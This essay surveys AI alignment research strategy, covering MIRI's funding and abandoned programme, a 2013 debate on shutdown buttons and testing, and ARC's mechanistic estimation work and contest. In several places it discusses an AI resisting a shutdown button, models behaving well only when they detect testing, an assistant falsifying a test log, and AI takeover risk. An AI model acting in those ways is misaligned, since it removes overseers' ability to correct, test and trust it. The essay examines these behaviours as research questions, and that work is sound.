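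In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, sooner than it had planned to reconsider. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher widely regarded in the field as outstanding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had found nobody of that standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. By 2017 it had also made several other grants in the area, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an endorsement.

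One enthusiastic expert is limited evidence, since a funder who consults enough experts may find one who likes almost anything. Open Philanthropy's conclusion was suitably modest. It remained sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions, but it now had a stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. The timing of the 2016 assessment also seems to have mattered, because the two weaker papers had laid the groundwork for logical induction, and most reviewers graded them before they could see that result.

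Later grants provide less evidence about the research. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI a two-year grant, which came to $2,652,500 after a later addition. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) that it saw the arguments for and against funding MIRI much as before, and that a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI another $7,703,750 in 2020.

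### Research that outsiders could not see

By then outsiders had much less to grade. In 2017 MIRI began a new programme that involved writing software to test its ideas and looking for an alternative to the methods used to train neural networks. In 2018 it decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because it feared advancing AI capabilities. Nate Soares added that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider that risk before sharing an idea with colleagues. He acknowledged that donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.

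He also explained why papers had been a poor record of MIRI's progress. He valued the work on logical induction less for any particular theorem than because, a few years earlier, nobody could have written down any theory of its kind. But once someone has cleared up a confusion, the answer usually sounds obvious, and he knew of no AI journal or conference where researchers could publish a paper just to report that they were less confused.

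In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reports that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work, partly because they thought it was moving too slowly to be ready before general AI arrived. A year earlier MIRI had still described its progress as steady, though it was disappointed with the concrete results.

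The 2016 review had graded different work, so this did not confirm its verdict. MIRI continued its research on agent foundations, and in the same update it praised a new theory of how to reason when every explanation under consideration may be false. A colleague later said that Soares and Yudkowsky thought their past alignment research had failed, but that they saw the results as coming too slowly rather than as worthless. In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, partly because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time.

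Even after working on the 2017 programme for years, Soares couldn't tell whether it had failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, because the subject was too difficult or because the underlying theory was wrong. The reviewers in 2016 had only a few papers to go on. They could find gaps in a proof, recognise skilled work and roughly estimate how long an expert would have needed. But their views on whether MIRI was working on the right problems depended largely on what they expected advanced AI to be like, and they couldn't work that out from their skill in mathematics or computer science.

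## Must safety be designed in from the start, or can it be added to what engineers build?

Theorists can wait to study a real AI if engineers can make it safe after learning to build it, but if safety depends on foundational design choices, someone has to work those out before there is an AI to study. Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei argued about this with Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, who represented MIRI, in the same October 2013 conversation in which Yudkowsky said that reality corrects beliefs but not goals. Steinhardt was then a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Amodei was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had called the meeting because he, Steinhardt and Amodei kept finding fault with MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) edited and paraphrased the transcript, so it does not always give the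 speakers' exact words.

### Safe foundations

Yudkowsky thought the builders of a general AI would have to work with safety in mind from the beginning. He had never had much hope of making a nearly finished system safe by handing its builders some research results. There might be a technique that makes any powerful system safe, whatever it consists of, but he didn't know what it would be and wasn't counting on it.

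Muehlhauser compared designing safe AI to writing autopilot software. Autopilot programmers want guarantees about what the system will and won't do, so they choose a very different architecture from the one that would take the least effort. He expected the fastest route to general AI to be "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow programs, which nobody would choose with safety in mind.

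Amodei asked how much of a safe AI needed rigorous foundations. If Google trained a network to recognise objects, and nobody could tell how it worked inside, would it already be unsafe to use that network as the AI's eyes? Yudkowsky said he was basically happy with it, because a vision module supplies beliefs and doesn't choose actions. He was also relaxed about a module that searches for proofs, since the rest of the system can check a proof however it was found. He wanted rigor in the parts that choose actions, and above all in those that let the system rewrite itself, where one error could permanently change its purpose. He thought designers who began with a safe architecture could tell where to use parts they didn't understand, but he was "much gloomier" about starting with such parts and trying to fit a safe architecture on top.

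Steinhardt thought that the more technical research people do on safety, the later engineers can add it. Building it in from the start requires the least research but much more outreach, because safety researchers then have to persuade everyone to build AI their way. Someone who doesn't expect to persuade the engineers should therefore want more safety research, but of a kind that works on whatever the engineers produce.

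In January 2014 he told Muehlhauser how he would explain the problem to other scientists. According to notes that MIRI (2014) published, he would point to the harm that badly engineered systems already do and to people's growing reliance on autonomous systems, then ask how to avoid unacceptable software errors. Explained this way, safety is a continuation of ordinary engineering. Muehlhauser had once drafted a similar explanation but said some people weren't excited by it.

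The two sides came closest to testing their views when Yudkowsky posed a problem about a shutdown button. He wanted a description of a machine that pursues a goal, can rewrite its own code, and has no reason to remove the button. Steinhardt first proposed a check that engineers could add to any program. A second program would run the original at no less than half its normal speed and stop it within 1,000 steps if a certain input changed from 0 to 1. Yudkowsky objected that this was a property of the computer and had nothing to do with the mind running on it, and that the machine would build another computer without the check as soon as it could.

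Steinhardt then suggested that the machine should pursue its goal only in ways that kept the shutdown mechanism working. Yudkowsky asked whether it would still put a hand in the way when someone reached for the button, and Steinhardt agreed that it would. He thought the hard version of the problem depended on several others, such as how a machine should reason about an environment that includes itself, and that researchers should start with those.

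Yudkowsky's objection applies only to a machine that can build or take over another computer. The added check works well on weaker programs, and operating systems stop programs in much the same way every day. The example therefore shows how an added safety measure could work for years and then fail as the system it constrains became more capable, but it doesn't show that such measures are useless.

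### Proofs and trials

Muehlhauser's other comparison was with a robot sent to Mars. Because failure is expensive, its builders test some parts statistically, prove things about others, and add spare hardware. Steinhardt thought the comparison was too optimistic, because a rover's surroundings are simple. "Space is really nice, because there's not that much stuff", he said. Everyone agreed that predicting the behaviour of a general AI would be far more complicated. Amodei asked whether engineers should respond by trying harder to get formal proofs, or by moving away from proofs and thinking statistically.

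In the summary that MIRI (2014) published with the transcript, Steinhardt says that statistical approaches can be very robust without strong assumptions, and that logical approaches are unlikely to scale to human-level AI. Yudkowsky answers that nobody could make a machine safe by observing that its past behaviour seemed nice and applying a statistical guarantee to those observations.

A statistical guarantee is a bound on the failure rate that testers infer from trials. Suppose they give a system 1,000 tasks and it fails none of them. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. For a failure rate of 0.3%, this is

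0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.3%, because at any higher rate there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures. In general, *n* trials without a failure give a bound of about 3/*n*. Yudkowsky spoke of wanting a 99.99999% chance that the machine would work. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 30 million trials without a failure.

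Yudkowsky accepted this reasoning. He said that if every trial was an independent draw from the same barrel, and the first 1,000 had gone well, he would trust the next one to have less than a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure. This is lower than the cautious bound of 0.3% because it is a best estimate. If every failure rate was equally likely at the outset, the estimate is 1 in 1,002.

He doubted that the trials people care about would be like the earlier ones. When someone tries a machine 10,000 times in simulation and then once in the real world, the last trial is of a different kind. This is a context change, a difference between the conditions in which people test a system and those in which they use it. In his example, a machine that makes people smile had a perfect record for as long as making them happy was the only way it could do so.

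The effect on the bound is easy to calculate. Let *q* be the share of cases in real use that are of a kind the testers never tried. The failure rate in those cases could be anything up to 100%, so the most that testers can say, with the same confidence as before, is that the overall rate is no higher than

(1 − *q*) × 0.3% + *q*.

If 1% of the cases are new, the bound rises from 0.3% to 1.3%. If 10% are new, it rises to 10.3%, and a million more trials of the old kind would only bring it down to 10%. If all the cases are new, the trials give no bound.

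Testers can reduce the problem by staging the new kind of case. Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 tasks were emergencies and the system handled all of them. For emergencies alone, the testers can only bound the failure rate at about 26%, because a system that failed 26% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through ten. They can stage more emergencies until they are satisfied. This works for any change that somebody has thought of and can stage. Yudkowsky worried that a machine's becoming superintelligent would change many things at once that nobody could have varied beforehand. He granted that coping with this was fundamentally similar to coping with everyday changes, and said this similarity was why there was any hope.

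In his question, Amodei overstated Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for formal proof. Yudkowsky thought logic suited transistors, and that chip designers were relying increasingly on proof rather than testing, but he thought the outside world was too uncertain and lacked the neat structure that logic requires. His machine would reason about the world in probabilities, and its designers would try to prove things about that reasoning, especially about how the machine rewrote itself.

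Yudkowsky wanted proof there because small risks add up. If each change a machine makes to itself has an independent 0.1% chance of spoiling its goals, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 changes is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 90%, designers would have to cut the risk per change to about one in 9,500. He hoped for a core that would work every time, so that the risk did not grow with each change, but he acknowledged that people might be able to prove only something weaker.

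His criticism of testing is mathematically correct. A change of context can also break a proof's assumptions, but the proof's author has to write them down, so others can ask whether they will still hold for a more capable machine. A tester may not know which features of the tests mattered.

### Whether theory can wait

Karnofsky accepted that people would have to solve the philosophical problems, but found it odd to attempt this by pure theory in 2013. He thought it better to work on them when researchers had an actual AI to experiment on. He expected better tools to make the work orders of magnitude easier, and he put the chance of success without them at basically zero. Yudkowsky replied that development might be faster and harder to control than people would like, possibly leaving no time to use the tools once they were good enough. He also wasn't sure that an AI could be extremely helpful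 with these problems and still be safe.

Karnofsky's proposed tool would work like a route planner, printing out a plan and leaving people to decide whether to follow it. Yudkowsky imagined asking such a tool to design a facility that makes proteins to cure malaria. The design might include the seed of another AI, labeled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", with an explanation too long for anyone to follow, and people might go ahead anyway. Amodei thought people would catch this by using tools that display the system's internal state. He suggested that their whole disagreement depended on how hard it would be to make AI transparent. Yudkowsky said that if safe AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because transparency was easier than he thought.

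Nate Soares later gave a more general argument for not waiting. He divided alignment research into work that many people can do in parallel and work in which each step depends on the one before. Suppose that 900 person-years of the research can be done in parallel, that the rest takes 25 years however many people join in, and that general AI is 26 years away. Anything that brings general AI two years closer is then fatal, because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year part, even if it helps people finish all the parallel work.

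Soares thought more people could speed up most of the work of observing existing systems. Enough researchers with good enough instruments might come to understand an AI's thinking fairly well. He thought theoretical understanding was harder to speed up, because someone like Einstein or the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck may need to go away for several years to rebuild a subject's basic concepts. Fields also tend to grow up around slightly wrong concepts, which a new generation learns and then replaces. If this has to happen three times before people can see the control problem clearly, five years won't be enough, no matter how much money and talent arrive once the danger is obvious.

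Soares was thinking of human researchers. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what would happen if AI automated research in general. Limits on how much researchers can do in parallel could still slow progress, but AI systems might develop good judgement about what to investigate much faster than people do. That would shorten the work that has to be done in sequence, which Soares thought extra people could not speed up.

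Soares's historical examples show that some insights take years and can't be hurried by a larger team, but not that the control problem requires any such insight, or how many it would require in a row. If it requires 25 years of sequential work and general AI is only a few years away, starting immediately won't help either. MIRI reached a similar conclusion when it turned to policy. Soares wanted far more effort to go into agent foundations, but was too pessimistic about it to want everyone to depend on it.

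### The case for working with existing methods

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued for studying the kind of AI that people already knew how to build. He called a general AI "prosaic" if its makers needed no fundamentally new ideas about intelligence. He thought it plausible that a large neural network could do whatever people do quickly and without deliberation, that simple additions such as memory could extend this to the rest of human thought, and that a form of reinforcement learning could train the whole system. Researchers could then start work on aligning such systems immediately, because they knew roughly what the systems would look like. If general AI did arrive this way, it might arrive soon, leaving researchers who had waited for a deeper theory little time to work on alignment.

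In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, went further and argued that basically all the progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition. He expected alignment to go the same way and was very sceptical that MIRI's abstract work on decisions would help. He estimated that about 300 people were working on alignment, compared with perhaps 100,000 on machine learning as a whole. He wrote that so little effort would not have been enough to build GPT-4, and that the lack of a solution to alignment was therefore almost no evidence that the problem was insoluble.

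Aschenbrenner didn't think existing methods would be enough, though. Training on people's ratings depends on people being able to judge the answers, so he expected it to fail once a model could propose, say, hundreds of thousands of lines of code that nobody could follow. He wanted researchers to reason about which methods might still work at that point, then test them on current models. On this view, conceptual research is important as long as an experiment follows soon.

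The history of deep learning is good evidence for his view where researchers can use a score to decide which tricks to keep. Researchers at Anthropic point out that many alignment failures now have public benchmarks too, including deception and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards). They contrast these with problems that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows. The history is weaker evidence that experiments will solve these harder problems.

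Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says in *No, alignment isn't solved*, a news article in Transformer, that simple methods of scalable oversight have worked better than he expected, but that people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped.

### How the predictions fared

Engineers built general systems from trained networks without anyone first designing a safe foundation. Muehlhauser had foreseen that machine learning would be the fastest route to general AI, but Yudkowsky thought in 2013 that neural networks had lost out to more transparent methods. Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Christiano's forecast was better than Muehlhauser's or Yudkowsky's. He made it before the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and when he reread it in 2026, he still found it a good description of AI.

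It is too late to design safety into existing systems from the start. Companies do most safety training after pretraining. This is near the late end of Steinhardt's scale, where he thought engineers would need the most safety research.

Yudkowsky's best hope, that AI would turn out to be easy to see into, has not come true so far. Christiano calls a current model a giant black box of incomprehensible arithmetic. He can count how many random mathematics problems a model solves, but he can't predict the number by studying how the model works. For the same reason, he says, people have no idea which changes in its inputs might cause a model to stop working. This is the problem of context change, and it remains ten years after Christiano recommended working on such systems.

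In August 2026 Christiano wrote that "modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent". They take unintended actions to succeed at a task or appear to succeed. Developers can penalise this when they see it, but a model may learn only to try harder to avoid the penalty. Christiano also thinks that AI systems can already detect when people are evaluating them, so a model whose only goal was to be used as widely as possible would behave well in every test. If so, even millions of tests without a failure would limit its failure rate only in situations it believes are tests.

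Even so, Christiano thinks existing methods will probably keep working for some time. He guesses there is a 20–30% chance that they break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that people could no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He gives a similar chance of an AI takeover, but calls the similarity partly a coincidence, because people might apply sound methods badly or find new ones in time.

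One commenter found the estimate confusing, since methods that already fail to align today's systems can hardly be said to scale. Christiano answered that existing systems won't take over, and that developers could push the existing methods much harder than they do. The commenter was not persuaded, and wrote that most alignment work in practice consists of more reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely associated with good behaviour, and that no technique now in use has a real chance of working for superintelligence. The commenter also said that recent cybersecurity incidents had happened at roughly similar rates with all models, although their makers differed greatly in their approach to alignment and their investment in it. This would be strong evidence that the added safety measures do little, but it was the commenter's impression and came without figures. Christiano said only that he gave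 such measures a higher chance of helping than the commenter did.

He concludes that some people should prepare now for a breakdown. He doubts Karnofsky's suggestion that they could leave it until later. Delaying dangerous systems might give people months or years, but probably not decades, and emergencies would take up much of their attention. AI could help, but its conceptual research might still be "slop" that only looks good. He also doesn't expect to learn much from watching the methods fail. He sees no conceptual difference between a model that hacks into a company to earn a reward in training and one that tries to take over a government.

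Christiano has therefore gone back to leading ARC, which is looking for a theory of how trained networks work. He now believes that he underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and that it should make up the large majority of alignment research. He also says that one of the main arguments against a project like his is that existing methods may well be good enough in principle, and the greater danger would then be that developers don't apply them well enough.

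## Can a theoretical programme say in advance what would count as failure?

Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to predict what a neural network will do by analysing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To measure its progress, ARC compares its predictions with those of the simplest rival method, which is to run the network on random inputs and average the results. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) write in *Competing with sampling* that the goal of competing with this method is more concrete than ARC's earlier goals and more closely connected to useful applications.

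In one simple scheme for making a model safe, developers build a detector that labels each of the model's outputs as catastrophic or harmless. They then look for inputs that lead to catastrophes and train the model to avoid causing them. A clever enough model might fool the detector. Even with a perfect detector, developers would need to know how often catastrophes happen, and if catastrophes are very rare, testing random inputs may never produce one.

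Suppose that the detector reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold, and that each holds in one case in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability that all three hold is

10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ trials to see this once. Someone who knew from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions were independent could estimate the probability of each with about a million trials and multiply the results, using about three million trials in all.

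The multiplication is right only if the conditions are independent. If one hidden cause produced all three, they might always occur together. Catastrophes would then happen once in a million cases, a trillion times as often as estimated.

ARC intends its explanations of a network's structure for a program, which would use them to calculate estimates. An explanation might be as large as the network and just as hard to follow, and ARC doesn't expect people to read it. Most interpretability researchers instead look for a partial account that people can understand. Christiano plans to explain a model's behaviour in training, use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour elsewhere, and then train the model against those predictions.

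### The matching sampling principle

If a network's output has variance σ² across inputs, averaging it over *N* random inputs estimates its mean with a mean squared error of σ²/*N*. ARC conjectures that for any type of network and any *N*, some mechanistic estimate is at least this accurate, on average, for about the same amount of computing, and calls this the matching sampling principle. The method may use an explanation of the network's structure that is roughly no longer than the list of its weights.

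The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC closed it by requiring a single explanation to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network. Another version also requires a program to find the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network. A safe model might then cost twice as much as an ordinary one, which Neyman and colleagues consider a small price for avoiding a catastrophe.

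The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unexamined cases resemble examined ones. ARC researcher Michael Winer gives an example from number theory in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The task is to estimate the average score of all whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion), where a number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 12 scores −1 because it has three prime factors (2 × 2 × 3).

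Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and 520 of them score +1. Sampling assumes the other numbers are similar, so it gives an estimate of 0.04. A mechanistic estimate might instead assume that both scores are equally common and that one number's score doesn't depend on another's. In that case we can't infer anything about the rest from the numbers we checked, so the estimate is 40 divided by a billion, or practically zero. This is much closer to the truth, but it could have been terrible if the assumption had been wrong.

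The rule appeals to people who worry that a model may behave well only because it can tell it is being tested. Under this rule, good behaviour in tests would not by itself lower the estimated risk in other situations.

The conjecture rests on the no-coincidence principle, which holds that if something happens that is extremely improbable by a rough calculation, there is a reason for it. Neyman and colleagues imagine a circuit with 100 binary inputs that, by a rough calculation, should output 1 half the time but does so only 49% of the time. Sampling about 10,000 inputs is enough to detect the difference. With 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, a gap this large can't be luck, so something about the circuit must explain it.

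Perhaps only 10 of the inputs matter. Then there are just 1,024 different cases, and the circuit may output 1 in 49% of them by chance. The explanation only has to point out that the other 90 inputs don't matter, and the method can check the 1,024 cases.

Christiano thinks the no-coincidence principle is very likely true, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly all such surprises. He is less confident of a second assumption, that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it. Training finds very complex behaviours automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar search could find explanations for them, but Christiano puts the chance of this at less than 50%.

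### Networks that have learned nothing

ARC has had its best results with networks whose weights are random. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks with *n* neurons in each layer. Each neuron multiplies each output of the layer below by a weight and adds up the results. It passes on the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution (a bell curve). The task is to find a given network's average output over all such inputs.

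Their method passes summary statistics from layer to layer instead of running inputs through the network. At the start, every input has mean 0 and variance 1, and no two inputs are correlated. The total in a first-layer neuron is then also normal, with mean 0 and a variance σ² equal to the sum of the neuron's squared weights, which is about 2 in these networks. Replacing the negative totals by zero gives an average output of

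σ/√(2π) ≈ 0.56.

The mean total in a second-layer neuron is the sum of such averages, each multiplied by the corresponding weight.

From the second layer on, the totals are correlated and no longer exactly normal. Wu and colleagues therefore track statistics called cumulants. The first-order ones are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher orders measure departures from a normal distribution. In a wide network, each total combines many small contributions, which makes it nearly normal, so the first few orders describe the totals fairly well. Tracking more orders makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computing.

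For networks of a fixed depth, the best version of the method is provably faster than sampling by a factor proportional to *n* when the required error is small enough. The proof covers neurons that apply polynomials, but the method also worked in experiments with ordinary neurons. In networks with 4 hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling across amounts of computing spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases it needed less than a hundredth of the computing for the same accuracy.

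The results on rare events matter more for safety. Hilton (2026) explains in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that *N* random trials are essentially useless for events with a probability well below 1/*N*. With a similar amount of computing, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/*N* with a relative error under 30%. For a million trials, that would be an event with a probability of one in 100 million, which the trials would have a 99% chance of missing.

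Hilton hopes that developers will eventually train models against such estimates, so that a model could learn to avoid a dangerous event that never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training one network to imitate another. The method worked but was no better than ordinary training.

Hilton compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction. The next step, which he expects to be much harder, would be to keep the estimate accurate as training changes the weights. A random network also has no hidden aims, so these results don't yet show that such estimates could detect a deceptive model.

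### AlgZoo

Even tiny networks are hard to explain once trained. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters each. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

One of the networks has 10 parameters, handles lists of two numbers and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 lists. ARC's researchers explained its mistakes by treating the two numbers as a point in a plane, which divides into wedges where the network applies a single linear formula. The network gives the right answer except in a thin sliver beside the diagonal, where the two numbers are nearly equal. They calculated the sliver's size from the weights, and it closely matched the observed error rate.

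The researchers more or less understand a network with 32 parameters, which handles three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The next one they studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. The number of wedges grows exponentially as the calculation gets longer, so they could not check every wedge in the larger network.

They did find neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that do the same but leave out one entry. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number, since the maximum falls only when the largest entry is left out. They used the idea to build by hand a somewhat larger network that is right 99% of the time. But they had worked out only 5 of the trained network's 16 hidden neurons, and they couldn't calculate its 95.3% accuracy from its weights.

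Many interpretability researchers would count this as a good partial explanation. ARC counts it as incomplete because it doesn't yield an accurate enough estimate. ARC says that matching random sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough. The method has to work on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so a lucky guess wouldn't qualify.

A commenter on a post by Christiano claimed to have a tool that calculates this network's accuracy exactly from its weights, but kept the code private. The result matched a figure from random trials to six decimal places. Agreement that close would normally take tens of billions of trials, so both figures may have come from the same trials.

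Two of the best-known interpretability teams no longer make full explanation their main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can get feedback from experiments. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, whose team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers already need ways to monitor what happens inside them. If dangerous systems are close, this may be the better use of the teams' time even if ARC is right that full explanations exist.

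### An open contest

In June 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the contest organiser AIcrowd invited anyone to improve on ARC's method for estimating the average output of random networks. Under the rules in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, entrants write a program that estimates this average from a network's weights, within a limit on computing. They may use any method, including sampling. ARC acknowledged that its own method broke down as networks got deeper, but it strongly expected that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling.

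Wu and colleagues had conjectured how much depth would hurt. If a network has *L* hidden layers of *n* neurons and the method tracks cumulants up to order *K*, they expected the error to be no more than a constant times (*L*/*n*)ᴷ. The contest used networks of several shapes:

| Networks | Layers | Width | Layers ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment by Wu and colleagues | 4 | 256 | 1/64 |
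| Contest warm-up | 8 | 256 | 1/32 |
| Contest Phase 1 | 32 | 256 | 1/8 |
| Contest Phase 2 | 16 | 1,024 | 1/64 |

For *K* = 3, the bound is 8³ = 512 times as high for the Phase 1 networks as for those in the original experiment.

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the leading methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations of sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an unofficial survey that a participant wrote with help from a language model, gives more detail. The scores combine error with computing used, and lower is better. Plain random sampling scored about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. The leading entries with published descriptions scored about 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ by replacing random inputs with up to 66,048 inputs spread very evenly over all directions, each paired with its opposite. A mechanistic entry by Team Puffi scored 16.5 × 10⁻⁷, worse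 than plain sampling.

These figures predate the private retest that was to decide the prizes, but they agree with the organisers' summary. Some are also encouraging for ARC. On a common set of 30 networks, Team Puffi's mechanistic method had 77% less error in the last layer than ARC's third-order method. The team's best entry relied mainly on chosen inputs, but correcting its result with a mechanistic estimate from partway through the network reduced the error by about 18%.

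Another participant tested how well a method could do if it knew the true means and covariances at every layer. It scored 0.55 × 10⁻⁷, better than the leading published entries. Entrants don't have the true values, so they couldn't use this method, but the result suggests that means and covariances contain enough information and that the difficulty is in calculating them accurately through 32 layers.

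For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. ARC had said at the outset that it expected to change the networks between rounds, and its theorem had always applied only to networks that were wide enough for their depth, which weakens the impression that the criteria for success were changed partway through. Entrants could also still win by sampling. An early Phase 2 entry, *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), gave three quarters of the weight to a propagation method and one quarter to sampling, and did better than either alone. But that was one team's result on a public test set in August, before submissions closed on 17 October, so it doesn't show which approach won.

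The Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* offer separate prizes for methods that most improve understanding, and ARC says it is most interested in mechanistic methods for those prizes. The main prizes test ARC's expectations more fairly because an entrant can win one with a method that ARC hoped to see beaten.

### What would count as failure

In August 2026 Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, extend its methods to models trained on real-world data, and answer questions that sampling cannot answer. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

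He called the programme "a specific and falsifiable technical bet". He saw a significant probability that ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months, or by August 2027, if it was going to fail. Suppose that "significant" means one half. Of 100 such programmes, 10 would succeed, 45 would visibly fail within the year and 45 would fail later. A programme that survived the year would have a 10 in 55 chance of success, or about 18%, so surviving would be only modestly encouraging.

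MIRI's earlier theoretical work had no comparable test. Its researchers could count how many of their 17 desired properties logical induction had, but the count didn't show whether such results were bringing them closer to controlling a machine. When MIRI gave up its 2017 programme after more than three years, Soares couldn't tell whether the idea or its execution was at fault. If ARC's researchers can't match random sampling on a network with 432 parameters, both they and outsiders can see that they have failed.

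But Christiano didn't specify a result that would make ARC stop. He said ARC was prepared to give up on a method that didn't scale as well as training itself. Winer is more worried about the next stage of the plan, in which ARC has to identify the structure that training has added to a network and use it to improve an estimate. ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this, and Winer wrote that continued failure "will be a huge red flag". Neither criterion has a deadline, so ARC could always decide it needed more time.

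The tests can show whether ARC's researchers are making progress, but failing them would not refute the matching sampling principle either. The principle asserts that a suitable method exists, and people who fail to find one may have looked in the wrong place. A critic also can't prove that no such method exists while "mechanistic" has no definition.

### Parts of the plan that have no test

Even an excellent method for estimating averages would not complete ARC's plan. Nobody can work out from a network's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework, for instance, so ARC has to learn this from samples of real use. Winer thinks sampling is acceptable here because nothing has shaped the world's data to fool people, as training may have shaped a model. This seems right for ordinary users, but not for attackers who design inputs to make a model fail.

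ARC also has to decide what to align a model to. Its methods need a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs or their effects on the world, even if it is far too slow to use in practice. Winer suggests that an AI could leave hard questions to its user's later judgement. It would then have to make the world better according to that judgement, without manipulating the user into approving. He considers this the most neglected part of the plan and expects it to be years before ARC can test any technique for it.

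Another hope is to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason. An assistant might normally report that a program passed its tests because it ran them, but one day give the same report because it had altered the test log. The mechanism behind the report would be different. ARC calls the proposed solution mechanistic anomaly detection. Winer writes that nobody has managed to state it as a well-defined conjecture, and that he can't begin to explain how it would work. Work on it is mostly on hold.

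ARC's approach could fail even on well-defined questions because of program obfuscation. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled by a method called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs are equally long and always give the same outputs, nobody with realistic computing power could tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Winer thinks that if a network's workings were hidden this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore proposes to watch the whole of training and record each new structure as it appears in the weights. A developer could do this with its own model, but a regulator would need more than the finished network. ARC also has not yet shown that it can recognise the structures as they form.

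A commenter on Christiano's August post objected that no amount of information about a network would show whether it served human purposes. The commenter saw alignment as a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant and what happens as a result. Following an instruction to the letter may be helpful in one setting and negligent in another, and the facts that determine which may lie outside both the instruction and the model. For example, judging whether an employee did what a manager intended requires knowing why the manager made the request and whether circumstances have changed since. The commenter accepted that mechanistic explanations could give strong assurance about narrower matters, such as whether a system had used prohibited data.

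This doesn't refute ARC's plan, because ARC doesn't propose to find human intentions in the weights. People would still have to choose the questions, and they would use the method to estimate the answers. Christiano told another commenter that the method would never show that a model was trying to take over. But people could ask for the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and he expected the estimate to rise sharply once a model began such an attempt. He admitted that this could miss a takeover that the investigation would fail to notice. To deal with that, ARC would have to find a way to refer to the causes of what people observe, and he said his thoughts on how to do this were "far from a complete story".

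## Can theory later supply designs that are provably sound?

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate how often a model would do harm. A proof of safety would be stronger, because it would also cover cases that nobody had tried. But such a proof holds only if its assumptions about the world are correct, and it covers only what its specification includes.

Suppose a heater's controls bring a room each hour to 20 + *w* degrees, where *w* stands for outside disturbances such as wind and sunshine. The model of the world is that *w* is never more than 2 in size. The specification is that the room must stay between 18 and 22 degrees. If −2 ≤ *w* ≤ 2, then

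18 ≤ 20 + *w* ≤ 22,

so the heater provably meets its specification.

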